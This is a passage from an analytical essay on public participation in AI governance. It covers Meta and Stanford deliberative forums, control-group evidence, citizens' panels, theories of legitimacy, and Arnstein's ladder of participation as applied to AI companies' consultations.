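Participants also picked up facts and opinions that did not suit the sponsor. In 2023, agreement that chatbots reproduce the biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points in Spain and the United States, and participants in every country improved most on the quiz item about chatbots making things up. But fewer people in all four countries thought that chatbots would make students lose their ability to think critically, and in Brazil agreement fell by 7.1 points. It's hard to know whether to call that learning, since the worry may turn out to be justified.

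### What happened to opinions about the glasses

The glasses forum gives the clearest case of opinion moving away from what a technology company might want. One proposal was that AI glasses should always process the wearer's surroundings and decide when to record. Opposition among American participants rose from 54.7% to 72.7%. Participants worried about leaks of their own data and about the privacy of people recorded without consent.

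On balance, few of the new opponents in the United States can have been former supporters, because support fell only from 18.2% to 16.0%. The share in the middle fell by 6.4 points and the share with no answer by 9.4, so Americans mostly seem to have formed an opinion on something they hadn't thought about before. In India, people did change their minds. Support for the proposal fell from 52.5% before the forum to 39.4% after it, while opposition rose from 30.1% to a majority of 51.8%.

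The share of Americans who wanted no rules about using AI glasses in public also fell, from 35.8% to 24.3%. Yet the share who thought the glasses would be valuable for developing skills in office jobs rose from 44.9% to 54.5%. These opinions are consistent, because a person can find the glasses more useful than she expected and still think they should record only when she tells them to.

This is decent evidence that the forum did not simply sell Meta's products to the participants, but the choice of proposals limits how much it proves. People considered glasses that record automatically, glasses that ask permission first and glasses that record only on command. The third option was by far the most popular with Americans, rising from 72.5% to 85.5%, and a company can easily accept it. No proposal required the consent of the people being filmed, although participants raised that concern. Participants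 could have opposed the most intrusive product while growing more comfortable with the others.

### Safeguards against steering

The lab takes several precautions. An advisory committee checks the briefing materials, which must include arguments on both sides, and supplies many of the experts. Participants choose the questions for the panels, so the organisers can't stop a group from asking the experts about an awkward subject. Meta says that it develops the materials with the lab and other outside experts, and that panellists correct misinformation that comes up in the discussions.

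How much an outsider can trust this process depends on who sits on the committee. The reports on the glasses forum call it "distinguished" but don't name its members. The lab was more open about a separate forum on AI agents, also held in November 2025, with 503 participants and six companies including Meta and Microsoft. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* names the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, and the Collective Intelligence Project among the organisations that vetted the briefing, and says that some of those involved also served on the panels. A reader can look these groups up and judge whether they would have objected to a slanted briefing. It is a little worrying that Meta's own account of its forums describes panels of "industry experts", while Stanford's reports describe "competing experts".

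In the American survey, 20% of participants agreed that "the discussion platform sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions", as did 50.9% in India. The statement doesn't specify the direction of the influence. The platform's software prompts groups to consider opposing arguments, which participants might reasonably have considered an attempt to influence them. Indian participants may also have been inclined to agree with any statement in the survey, since more than 90% endorsed favourable statements about the same platform. But 20% of American participants is too many to dismiss, and a single follow-up question would have shown whether they felt pushed to favour AI, to oppose it or only to move on to the next agenda item.

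The format may have had a subtler influence. An automated moderator ran the discussions, and a chatbot confined to vetted material answered questions about the briefing. Of the American participants, 57.9% spent no time using AI tools for work or school. Some of them may have based their opinion of AI partly on these two systems, which the organisers had designed for the occasion. The surveys did not test for this.

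### What a control group can show

People's answers can change between two surveys for reasons unrelated to a forum. They may read the news, recognise a quiz question from the first survey, or try a chatbot because that survey made them curious. The same things can happen to the control group, so researchers can subtract its change from the participants' change and attribute the rest to the forum with more confidence.

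Chang and colleagues did this for 36 of the proposals in the 2023 forum. People rated each one from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support), and three of the results show why the subtraction matters:

| Country and proposal | Participants' change | Control group's change | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: chatbots should use past conversations even if the user is not informed | −0.97 | −0.37 | −0.60 |
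| Spain: chatbots should use past conversations if the user is informed and can delete them | +0.83 | −0.16 | +0.99 |
| Germany: chatbots should be as humanlike as possible even if the user is not informed | −0.69 | −0.50 | −0.19 |

German participants turned against chatbots that secretly pass for human, but a control group who stayed at home changed their minds nearly as much, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Surveying only the participants would have made the forum seem responsible for the change. In the United States, over a third of the change in views on past conversations also happened without the forum. In Spain, the control group moved slightly in the opposite direction from the participants, so the forum's effect was larger than the change among participants alone.

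American participants' average ratings changed by a statistically significant amount on 16 of the 36 proposals, but only four effects remained significant after Chang and colleagues subtracted the control group's changes. Some of the other twelve may have been real, since subtracting one uncertain estimate from another makes the result less precise. Across the four countries, 30 of the 144 comparisons were significant. Chance alone would produce about seven, so the forum evidently did change some opinions. In three of the countries, its largest effect was on opinions about chatbots' use of past conversations. Participants became warier of secret use or happier with use that people could control.

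This comparison covers only the policy proposals. Chang and colleagues report no equivalent for the quiz or for the share of people who see AI as positive, so even for the best-analysed forum, it is unclear how much of the learning or new enthusiasm came from taking part.

The later reports do not compare how the participants and the control group changed. CDDRL's summary of the 2024 forum describes a control group of about 1,000 people as similar to the participants in demographics and in attitudes to AI. Both reports on the glasses forum say that the control group makes it possible to isolate the changes that deliberation caused, but they compare the groups only at the start. The rise in opposition to always-on glasses and the gains on the quiz are therefore simple before-and-after differences. Since the control group took both surveys, the lab must have the figures needed to compare the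 changes.

Some of these changes are probably real effects of deliberation. News coverage between the two surveys is unlikely to have taught a quarter of the American participants what "frontier AI" means. A general trend is also unlikely to explain why Americans felt more positive about AI after deliberating, because the longer trend ran the other way. At the end of the 2023 forum, 54.4% of American participants saw AI as positive for their lives, but only 38.2% of the new American sample did at the start of the 2025 forum, a drop larger than the gain from a weekend of deliberation.

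A full comparison would still have two weaknesses. First, people drop out unevenly. In 2023, 39% of those invited to the forum took part, whereas 74% of the control group completed the second survey. Serban's *Deliberating AI in India* describes an Indian Deliberative Poll in which 271 of the 570 people in the two groups completed the survey after deliberation. Second, as with America in One Room, the people who took part may have been changing their views anyway.

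The other weakness is that the control group received no briefing. If participants learn more than people who did nothing, the cause could be the discussion, the experts or the 50 pages of reading. A second control group that was sent the briefing but didn't attend the forum would help to isolate the effect of the reading. This matters because posting someone a booklet costs much less than running a forum. If that group did as well on the quiz as the participants, the case for deliberation would have to rest on benefits other than factual knowledge.

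### Panels that no AI company ran

Governments and universities have also held panels on AI, which gave participants more time and were not run by companies selling a chatbot. During its presidency of the Council of the European Union, Belgium convened 60 citizens, drawn by lot, to discuss the future of AI in the EU. They met between February and April 2024, according to their report, published by Missions Publiques (2024), an organisation that runs public consultations. On the last day, every member could comment on the draft, and the organisers either worked the comments into the text or added them at the end. The final report contains nine key messages. It opens with a member's poem that begins with TNT and the splitting of the atom, which does not suggest that anyone had persuaded the panel to be uncritically optimistic.

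Members felt they had learned. The Belgian Foreign Ministry quotes one participant, Anse, who said she was "learning a lot from it" and had never felt she was wasting her time. Another, Samuel, often had to explain to his friends what a citizens' panel was, and had come to trust the process himself. Bürgerrat, a German website about citizens' assemblies, quotes a panellist who found the experience "highly educational" and was pleased that members thought about under-represented groups as well as their own interests. According to the ministry's *Citizen's panel on AI issues*, members had to overcome their apprehension about such a complex subject.

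These accounts describe much of what Mill and Pateman hoped for. But they are testimonials, and a ministry of the government that organised the panel published two of them. An official website is unlikely to quote members who were bored. Stanford's quiz is crude, but participants could at least score badly on it.

Education was an explicit aim of a Swiss assembly in November 2025. The EPFL AI Center, part of a technical university in Lausanne, ran it with researchers at the University of Geneva and a group called Demoscan. The centre's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* says that its mission includes helping to form "informed and critical citizens". The organisers also surveyed 734 residents of French-speaking Switzerland. According to the centre, the 40 participants produced 20 proposals and drafted and approved the final wording themselves. They called for labels on human-made work, stronger copyright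 and support for people whose jobs change.

Drafting a workable proposal on copyright takes more understanding than choosing the right definition from a list, so the text is some evidence that the group learned. It doesn't show that each member did, because three well-informed members can write a paragraph that 37 others approve. It also doesn't show how much any of them knew at the beginning.

The Swiss participants also asked for efforts to raise awareness of AI among all audiences. Stanford's 2025 forum on AI agents likewise pointed to a need for better public understanding of these systems. Perhaps people who study AI for a few days discover how little they and their neighbours know about it. That would be useful to learn, but a quiz that only counts right answers would not measure it.

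### After everyone goes home

None of these results shows what participants remember a year later. The published findings of Meta's forums end with the survey that followed each event, whereas the researchers behind America in One Room went back to their participants and found that most of the large shifts in opinion had faded. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* announced calls with people from every forum since 2022 to tell them about the findings and Meta's response, such as the tool for muting speech in virtual worlds that Meta says the 2022 forum helped to bring about. This might teach participants something about how a company makes decisions. Stanford could also have used the calls to repeat the quiz and measure what participants remembered.

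Meta has agreed to support independent researchers who want to analyse the forum data. They could start by comparing the quiz scores of participants and the control group, which would not require a new survey.

Even if the knowledge lasts, very few people would gain it directly. Belgium's 60 panellists are about one in 200,000 of the population, so the wider public can learn from such a panel only if somebody tells them about it, as happened with Samuel's friends. The panellists wrote that they were surprised at how little interest the Belgian media took. Connected by Data's *Belgian Citizens' Panel on AI* (2024) quotes this complaint sympathetically, because the organisation had the same experience when it ran the People's Panel on AI in the United Kingdom. The organisation's report on that panel and an independent evaluation both noted that it had not attracted the mainstream coverage its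 organisers wanted.

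## Does public involvement make the rules for AI legitimate?

Most people who use a chatbot will never sit on a panel about its rules, and few will hear that one was held, but the resulting rules still apply to them. If public involvement makes those rules legitimate, it has to make them legitimate for these people too.

### The right to rule and the belief in it

Legitimacy can mean the right to make a rule (the normative sense) or people's belief in that right (the sociological sense). In *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), the law professor Gilad Abiri mostly uses the word in the sociological sense, and quotes a definition that allows citizens to hold this belief "whether warranted or not".

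A consultation can make people believe a rule is legitimate without making it legitimate. Suppose a company has already decided that its chatbot won't discuss a certain topic. It surveys 1,000 people, ignores their answers, keeps the rule and announces that it consulted the public. People who see the announcement may well think better of the rule, because they reasonably assume that a consultation affects the result. But the people surveyed could not have changed anything, so the survey gives nobody more reason to accept the rule.

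Abiri points out that rulers whose subjects don't believe in their legitimacy have to depend on surveillance and force, which makes their power fragile. A government needs millions of people to pay their taxes, but a chatbot's refusal takes effect whether or not the user thinks the company had any right to program it. A developer can therefore operate for a long time with very little sociological legitimacy, and its success is poor evidence that it has normative legitimacy.

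### Fair rules for people who disagree

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, says that developers' main task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, rather than to find the true moral theory. He argues that reasonable people would still disagree about which theory was true, so a developer that acted on its favourite would be imposing it on everyone else.

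Gabriel discusses several ways to find such principles. Different moral traditions may already agree on some, such as basic human rights. Another method is to ask what people would choose behind Rawls's "veil of ignorance", where they do not know their own wealth, religion or talents and so cannot favour themselves. A developer could also combine people's actual views by voting or some other rule.

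Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, explain how disagreement creates a need for democracy. If someone could prove that a chatbot ought to refuse a request, the proof would justify the refusal without a vote. Nobody can prove this, and philosophers disagree even about whether such questions have a correct answer. Steingrüber and Baum call this missing justification a "justificatory gap". Supporters of democratic alignment hope to fill it by giving a fair say to everyone a rule affects.

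Only the last of Gabriel's methods requires the public to have a say, though. A philosopher can apply the veil of ignorance without consulting anyone, so Gabriel's argument supports fair principles more directly than it supports surveys or assemblies. The best reason to ask real people may be that philosophers are bad at imagining what others care about. The participants who wrote Anthropic's public constitution put more weight on accessibility for people with disabilities than the company had, and someone without a disability could easily overlook that need when reasoning behind the veil.

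Gabriel and his colleague Geoff Keeling also warn that aligning AI with one moral scheme may lead to "unjust value imposition or even domination". Steingrüber and Baum think the most promising version of this worry is that the rules coerce people, but they note that advocates of democratic control must first show that a chatbot's rules can be coercive. A novelist whose chatbot refuses to write a sex scene can try another chatbot, but a woman whose benefits office answers questions only through a chatbot has to use that one. The case for public control seems stronger where switching is harder, and Steingrüber and Baum accordingly recommend both safeguards against AI monopolies and a mixture of expert and public judgment.

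### Do more people make better decisions?

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, argues that democracy deserves respect partly because it tends to reach good decisions. In *Democratic Reason* (2013), she says that a group's judgment depends on both how able its members are and how differently they think. Ten excellent engineers with the same training may all get stuck at the same point, while a more varied group is more likely to include someone who can get past it.

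Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result, offers a different argument, based on the number of people taking part. If a question has a right answer and each of 101 people, judging independently, has a 55% chance of finding it, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. With 1,001 such people, that rises to more than 99.9%. But if each person has only a 45% chance, the majority of the 1,001 will almost certainly be wrong.

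Steingrüber and Baum doubt that this helps much with AI. Voters seldom judge independently, and members of a mini-public all read the same briefing, so one mistake in it can mislead them all. The theorem also applies to experts. If 15 experts each have a 70% chance of being right, their majority is right 95% of the time, more often than the majority of the 101 citizens. The theorem also assumes that there is a right answer, which is hard to reconcile with a case for democracy that started from doubt about whether moral questions have one. Landemore's point about diversity holds up better against the first two objections, because experts with similar training tend to make similar mistakes.

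In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore also cites Anthropic's public constitution as proof that public input "doesn't just confer legitimacy, it can make a model better". The model trained on it was less biased, but the difference was small and came from a single test of a small model.

Even a clear improvement in the rules would not settle who has the right to make them. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for aligning AI with people's aspirations instead of their flaws, distinguishes the legitimacy of a process from the quality of the norms it produces, since majorities have often endorsed discrimination. A company can also write an excellent rule without anyone having authorised it to do so.

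### What a few hundred people can authorise

Consent is the most familiar source of authority. A company could claim that its users consented by accepting its terms of service, even though few people read those terms and even fewer could say which values they agreed to. It could instead claim that a panel agreed on everyone's behalf.

A small group can legitimately make decisions that bind other people, as when twelve jurors send a stranger to prison. But jurors get their power from a law, and citizens can vote out the legislators who keep that law in force. No such law backed the 1,000 people in OpenAI's survey. Not everyone had an equal chance of being included, either, since participants had to read English.

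Defenders of mini-publics often argue that if the members are like the population, they should decide as the population would. This reasoning works well for opinion polls, where a random sample of 1,000 people usually comes within about three percentage points of the truth. But members of a mini-public learn things that other people don't. At Stanford's forum on AI glasses, for example, American participants turned sharply against constant recording. If the sample was good, the survey before the forum estimates what Americans thought, and the survey afterward estimates what they might think if they had studied the subject too. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that if such a panel had the final word, everyone else would have to defer blindly to its members.

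An organiser can avoid this by letting everyone vote on the panel's proposal, as British Columbia did with its Citizens' Assembly. In the 2005 referendum, 57.7% of voters supported the assembly's choice, just short of the 60% the government required, so the province kept its old system. The referendum gave every voter a share in the decision, though many of them knew nothing about the assembly or its reasons. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) defends random selection for governing AI, and Landemore now says that a global assembly should ideally be combined with local referendums.

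The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises the focus on temporary panels. It recommends studying enduring publics and how they shape collective behaviour. Facebook's users were something like an enduring public in 2009, when their protests made the company withdraw its new terms within weeks. A temporary panel can't object if the company reverses a decision after the panel has disbanded.

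### Himmelreich's case against democratising AI

In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich presents five objections to involving more people in more decisions about AI. The most basic is that calls for more participation do not answer a real demand for legitimation. People don't usually expect a newspaper to hold a referendum on its house style, and a developer could say that many of its own choices are similar.

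Himmelreich also argues that participation duplicates the work of existing institutions, and that the resources it takes create new injustices, since some people have far more spare time than others. He thinks it is morally short-sighted, because a popular process can overlook serious problems and create its own. His last objection is that participation is the wrong response to the injustices that led people to ask for it. If a bank's software keeps rejecting applicants from poor neighbourhoods, those applicants probably need a right of appeal and a regulator that can fine the bank more than they need a place in a workshop.

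Abiri would dispute the comparison with a newspaper. He argues that a few private firms now shape how whole societies get their information, and that their power is comparable to that of many states. This seems right for the largest chatbots but less so for the thousands of minor AI products. If so, Himmelreich's first objection succeeds against a general demand to democratise AI, but not against every demand to democratise a specific system.

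The objection that public participation duplicates existing institutions depends on what those institutions do. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), which proposes using law to guide the behaviour of AI systems, acknowledges that citizens can already contact legislators, comment on draft regulations and serve on juries. But it says that, with few exceptions, developers' current methods give the public no meaningful part in alignment and are not publicly accountable. Some choices about how AI should behave may also be unsuitable for legislation. For example, a law that told chatbots what to say about immigration would alarm many people.

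The time participation takes is a stronger objection to open meetings than to a paid panel drawn by lot, which needs only a few hundred people. Himmelreich's conclusion is also milder than his title suggests. He wants to make the administrative and executive bodies that carry out collective decisions more democratic. A regulator that consulted a citizens' panel before writing a rule might satisfy both him and some of the people he criticises.

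### When the company asks the questions

OpenAI chose the questions in its survey and could set the answers aside. A company that can reject the public's answers keeps whatever authority it had before, even if participants give it excellent reasons to change a rule and it acts on them.

Even a clear majority also lends a rule less support when the developer controls the questions. OpenAI concedes that participants judged each difference in isolation, so they could favour erotica without considering children's safety or emotional reliance on chatbots. Someone who rejects the rule can fairly reply that the majority never had to consider the main argument against it.

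Automation makes the process harder to defend to participants. OpenAI relied partly on models to turn rankings into proposed rules, and it admits that a process with many automated parts "may not offer enough legitimacy". If a participant asks how her ranking led to a particular sentence in the Model Spec, part of the explanation will be that a model judged that the sentence followed from her ranking.

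Landemore has a similar worry about using models to turn millions of opinions into one draft. If a single model writes it, every justification comes from the lab that built the model. She suggests having several models debate one another, which might leave a record of the positions they tried and abandoned, but a small number of labs would still control them. She also cites an Economist investigation that compared 25 models with the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs. The models tended to reflect a narrower range of moral views than people around the world hold. Such a model could easily leave out the unusual opinions that a consultation is supposed to discover.

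A company can reduce these problems by giving up some control in advance. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) sets out milestones for organisations that want to make their decisions more democratic, which outsiders could use to check how far a company has gone. According to Democracy Without Borders, Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas have suggested that a global citizens' assembly could replace OpenAI's appointed board or join it. Such an assembly could raise questions the company would prefer to avoid, and would be harder to ignore. OpenAI would have to agree to this unless a government imposed it.

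### A constitution with the law behind it

Abiri wants governments to involve the public in setting AI's principles. He argues that AI has a "political community deficit", because no self-governing community decides the principles it follows. His later essay, *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, applies this argument to Anthropic's 2026 constitution. He praises the document's seriousness and openness but says that openness does not give it public authorisation, because publishing a document does not make its authors accountable to the people it affects.

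Abiri's best example is the US Department of Defense's demand in February 2026 to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. These limits were in a contract. Anthropic's constitution played no part in the dispute because it does not govern the models the company supplies to the military. Abiri gives Anthropic credit for resisting, but he thinks legislatures and treaties should decide whether AI may identify bombing targets, and that the decision should not depend on one chief executive's courage.

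Abiri proposes a public constitution that developers would have to use, or have strong incentives to use, in training every frontier model in a given country. The process for writing it is shaped like an hourglass, an idea he takes partly from Jon Elster. It starts with a public education campaign, because Abiri thinks people do not yet know enough to take part. Many citizens then submit ideas through hearings and online consultations. A small group of experts, policymakers and representatives drafts the text, mostly in private so that its members can compromise. Finally, the public debates the draft and ratifies it, perhaps by referendum.

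Courts would help interpret the constitution. Suppose it forbids discrimination, and judges find that a lending system broke this rule by refusing qualified applicants from minority neighbourhoods. Developers would add the case to the training data for later models, which could also cite it when explaining a decision. Judges could do less about models already in use, because retraining one could cost up to $10 million, according to a 2023 estimate that Abiri cites.

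This proposal answers the objection about juries, because the drafters would get their power from a law and the public could reject what they wrote. Companies also could not ignore the result. But the proposal works only as well as the government that enforces it. A regime that rigs elections could hold a rigged referendum and then require every chatbot in the country to follow a constitution it claims the people chose. Even among democracies, a model used in fifty countries might be subject to fifty conflicting texts, and its developer might train it to follow the text from the biggest market.

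Abiri calls his proposal a thought experiment and recognises a further limit. He thinks people accept court decisions partly because judges belong to the community and can take part in its arguments. An AI system cannot do this, whoever wrote its principles.

### What people outside the room think

Researchers can measure whether people believe a decision is legitimate, even while philosophers argue about what gives anyone the right to make it. They usually describe a decision to a large sample of people, vary how it was made from one description to the next, and compare how respondents judge it.

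*Can the Use of Minipublics Backfire?* (2023), by Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere, reports an online experiment with 3,102 people in Belgium. Respondents tended to show more political support when the government fully adopted a mini-public's recommendations than when elected representatives decided without a mini-public. When the government did not adopt the recommendations, support was lower than without a mini-public. A company that overrules its participants may therefore lose goodwill among people who did not take part, which gives it a reason to consult only on questions where it expects to agree with the answer.

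Peter Esaiasson and colleagues (2019), in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, analysed a large number of experiments, some with written scenarios and some in real settings. They found that whether people like a decision is by far the strongest influence on whether they accept it, and concluded that governments can achieve little by changing procedures.

That conclusion may be too gloomy, because a small average effect can matter if it occurs among people who dislike the outcome. Suppose a company writes a rule by itself, and 80% of those who like the rule accept it, compared with 30% of those who dislike it. If a mini-public had proposed the same rule, the figures would have been 84% and 40%. Liking the rule makes a difference of 44 to 50 points, and the procedure makes a difference of only 4 to 10. But the 10-point gain is among people who have a reason to object,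 and their acceptance matters most for legitimacy. In *Process vs. Outcome?* (2022), Hannah Werner and Sofie Marien compare losers, the people who didn't get the outcome they wanted, under different procedures. They find that participatory procedures make losers think a decision fairer.

Outsiders also seem to care who the participants are. *It's Not Just the Taking Part that Counts* (2020), by Pow, van Dijk and Marien, reports a survey in Northern Ireland in which people were more supportive of a mini-public if they saw its members as like themselves. This is a correlation, so general trust in other people might explain both attitudes. The result still suggests that a company would gain more from telling users who took part than how many did.

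These studies concern public decisions, and people may react differently to a company. They might expect less of it and so mind less when it rejects advice, or they might suspect from the start that the exercise was marketing. A process can also influence only the people who have heard of it.

### An assembly on the pace of AI

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (September 2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and former digital minister, proposed a citizens' assembly to help set how fast the most powerful AI systems advance. The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI labs and national governments.

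They were responding to the events of 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower improvement in AI models and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours. Both promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. But the labs fear losing to one another, and the American and Chinese governments each fear that restraint would give the other an advantage.

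Landemore and Tang compare this to a stag hunt, a story from Rousseau. Hunters who stay together can catch a stag, but if one leaves to catch a hare, the others get nothing. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 4 to each of two countries, racing is worth 3 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth 0. A country then does better by slowing down if it thinks the other is more than 75% likely to do the same. If something raised each country's confidence that the other would slow down from 60% to 80%, both would slow down without anyone forcing them.

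For this they need verification and "a witness that is credible to all parties". Evaluators can supply some of the verification, but the labs would hire them and set the risk thresholds, so a rival government would have little reason to trust their conclusions. The assembly is meant to be the credible witness. It claims authority because it resembles humanity and is independent of everyone in the race, and no state's law backs it. Of the two senses of legitimacy, it relies mainly on the one based on belief. That may be enough for a witness, which needs to be believed, but it would not give the assembly a right to command a lab that had never agreed to obey.

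The argument also assumes that the players want the stag. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* that President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown that month, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". A government that believes this would most like to race while its rival slows down, so assuring it that the rival will slow down would make racing more attractive. Public opinion might change its calculation. In the five national polls that Hendrix compares, between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. But the questions were worded differently, and a poll does not measure how much people would give up for a slower pace.

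Landemore had already considered how a global process could have force without a law. In her August essay, she proposed a global constitution for AI, with a quick consultation through chatbots followed by slower assemblies. The constitution would bind governments as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights does. No court could enforce it, but a government that ignored it would damage its reputation and might lose access to shared safety research or supplies of chips. She suggested that the United Nations convene the final assembly.

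She accepts that a first draft based on chatbot users would have "limited legitimacy", but argues that early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected this. The comparison supports starting with an imperfect process, but it doesn't show that the women who lived under the early constitutions consented to them. People without access to a chatbot would be in a similar position until the later assemblies met.

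DemocracyNext, an organisation that works on citizens' assemblies, doubts that global assemblies produce anything specific enough to use. It points to the Global Citizens' Assembly on Climate, whose declaration included seven one-sentence statements, one of which affirmed the Paris Agreement. An assembly on the pace of AI would have to be far more specific, for instance about which model abilities should trigger a pause and who can end it.

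A citizens' assembly might do better with a narrower job. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that an assembly could set limits in advance for officials who have to act quickly in an emergency, and later review whether institutions had acted legitimately. Because a few hundred people scattered across the world can't decide overnight whether to stop a training run, they could decide beforehand what evidence an official needs to stop one, and then question the official who did.

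## Who benefits from participation, and when is it tokenism?

An assembly that can set limits for officials and question them afterwards has real power. The people who ranked answers for OpenAI or discussed AI glasses for Meta had no such power, although both companies presented the exercise as giving the public a voice. American city governments made similar promises to poor residents in the 1960s. The best-known account of what went wrong comes from someone who had advised the federal government on how to keep those promises.

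### Arnstein's eight rungs

Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) ranks eight kinds of participation by how much power they give participants. She had been chief adviser on citizen participation to Model Cities, a federal programme for rebuilding poor neighbourhoods, and many of her examples come from it.

She called the bottom two rungs non-participation, because their real aim is to let officials "educate" or "cure" the people who attend. On the lowest rung, manipulation, officials put residents on advisory committees to win their support. In one example, residents sign a proposal for a neighbourhood centre with doctors, welfare workers and employment specialists. Once it opens, they find that it only refers them to the same waiting lines across town. On the second rung, therapy, officials treat a grievance as a fault in the person who has it. A father in Pennsylvania took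 his seriously ill baby to a hospital, where a young doctor told him to go home and feed it sugar water. The baby died that afternoon. When the father complained to the local anti-poverty agency, its board invited him to child-care sessions for parents.

The three middle rungs are tokenism. People can hear and be heard, but they can't make sure anyone acts on what they say. The lowest of these rungs is informing, in which officials give residents information but no way to respond. At a meeting in Providence, Rhode Island, black representatives objected that the city planned four small playgrounds for the white half of a neighbourhood and two for the black half. An official gave a long technical explanation about costs per square foot. Most of the residents didn't understand it, and they endorsed the plan.

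Consultation, the fourth rung of Arnstein's ladder, includes attitude surveys, neighbourhood meetings and public hearings. Surveys repeatedly found that poor housewives most wanted playgrounds. Arnstein points out that most of the women didn't know what other options they had, and assumed they might get something if they asked for something small. They might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known free health insurance was possible. One woman complained that nothing ever came of the questions, except that the interviewer earned $3 an hour and her own washing didn't get done.

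On the fifth rung, placation, officials give a few hand-picked residents seats on a board where others hold the majority, or let a committee advise indefinitely while keeping the right to decide.

Only the top three rungs give citizens power. In a partnership, they negotiate with officials, and neither side can change the rules alone. Residents in Philadelphia won five of the 11 seats on a policy committee and a veto over plans before they went to the city council. They also got more than $20,000 a month for their organisation, which paid its leaders $7 a meeting, or about $60 in today's money. With delegated power, citizens have the dominant say over a particular plan. A residents' corporation in New Haven held 11 of the 21 seats on the city's board and controlled $110,000 of a $117,000 planning grant. With citizen control, the top rung, residents run a programme or institution themselves.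 No Model Cities programme reached this rung, because city councils kept the final say.

About 15 of the first 75 cities shared significant power with residents, and in all but one of those, angry residents had demanded it. Facebook likewise offered its users a binding vote only after they protested its new terms.

Public input into AI ranks low on Arnstein's scale whether it serves to educate people or to collect their opinions. An exercise that teaches people about AI but gives them no power belongs at the bottom, alongside the advisory committees. One that only collects opinions reaches the fourth rung, which Arnstein calls a "sham" if the organisers offer nothing more. She objects to teaching people and asking for their opinions only when these are offered as a substitute for power. She says that telling people their rights and options can be the most important first step, and she criticises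 cities for failing to train residents to understand the system they were dealing with.

She also gives a case in which consultation worked. Planners in Denver assumed that residents who paid high prices at local shops needed consumer education. When the planners asked them, the residents explained that the shopkeepers also gave credit and cashed their welfare cheques. The planners realised they had misunderstood the problem and agreed to set up new sources of credit instead of classes.

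### Is power all that people want?

Tritter and McCallum (2006), in *The snakes and ladders of user involvement*, criticise Arnstein for considering only power. They write about health services, where patients and professionals know different things and some patients may want to take part for its own sake. A man with diabetes might join a hospital's patient group to meet others with the disease and tell the nurses which leaflets make no sense, and he can succeed at both without controlling the budget.

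Collins and Ison (2006), in *Dare we jump off Arnstein's ladder?*, add that Arnstein's model doesn't help when people disagree about what the problem is. They studied the management of rivers and the land that drains into them. Suppose a town keeps flooding. Householders blame the farmers upstream, the farmers blame new housing, and the engineers want a wall. Putting one of these groups in charge won't reveal which is right. Collins and Ison recommend "social learning", in which everyone with a stake works out together what is going wrong, and their roles develop as they do.

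OpenAI and its survey respondents disagreed about tailored political arguments partly because they had different risks in mind, and a binding vote would not have revealed that difference.

Still, this criticism is more convincing for a patient group than for a company's consultation. The man with diabetes gets what he came for, but someone who answers a survey in the hope of influencing AI may enjoy the questions and still have no influence. Learning also doesn't protect people from an organiser who ignores them. The residents of the flooded town may come to understand their river well, and the engineers may build the wall anyway. Arnstein's ladder measures only power, so an organiser who claims that participants learned something needs separate evidence. Pateman wanted participants to have both power and learning, and thought that people learned by sharing in the decision.

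### Work, consultation and justice

*Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) classifies participation by the relationship between developers and everybody else. One category, participation as work, covers whatever people do that improves a system, whether or not they know it. Photographers, web designers and paid labellers contributed to ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled pictures that helped make modern image recognition possible. People also label pictures when they click on photographs to prove to a website that they are human. Much of this work happens without consent, credit or pay.

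In participation as consultation, developers run short projects to ask selected people for their views, much as city planners hold workshops. Participation as justice is a long partnership in which designers and a community are in frequent contact and produce something the community values. Sloane and colleagues doubt that companies can sustain such partnerships, because they are slow and depend on local conditions, while companies want products they can sell everywhere at little extra cost.

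Developers engage in participation-washing when they present labour, consultation or data gathering as shared decision-making. Ranking tasks make this easy because a survey respondent's task can look just like a paid rater's. When OpenAI announced its survey, it made clear that its own staff had made the decisions. Telling respondents that they were deciding would have been participation-washing.

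Companies have a motive to blur the distinction between real participation and tokenism. Corsi, Melis and colleagues argue in *From inclusion to illusion* (2025) that participation can work as branding, making a digital product look ethical without changing how the company behaves. They recommend examining who has power, what the goals are, who takes part and in what setting.

The abuse of participation is much older than AI. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) describes how Britain governed African colonies in the 1920s through local chiefs, which made it look as if local people took part in colonial rule. The authors, six of whom worked at Google or its AI company DeepMind, still want AI developers to use participation more. They say that, at its best, it supplies knowledge that experts lack and gives people new skills, useful contacts and more control over their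 lives.

They also describe the limits of participation. Someone can belong to a group without ever speaking or voting, so including people doesn't guarantee that they participate. Every invitation leaves somebody out, usually those who are worst off, read poorly or have no time to look for such opportunities. Most importantly, activities that private organisations convene "cannot stand in for democratic politics". Citizens of a democracy have a right to decide certain matters, and their officials have to answer to them, whereas a company's participants take part only at its invitation, however well it treats them.

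### What 80 AI projects put on the table

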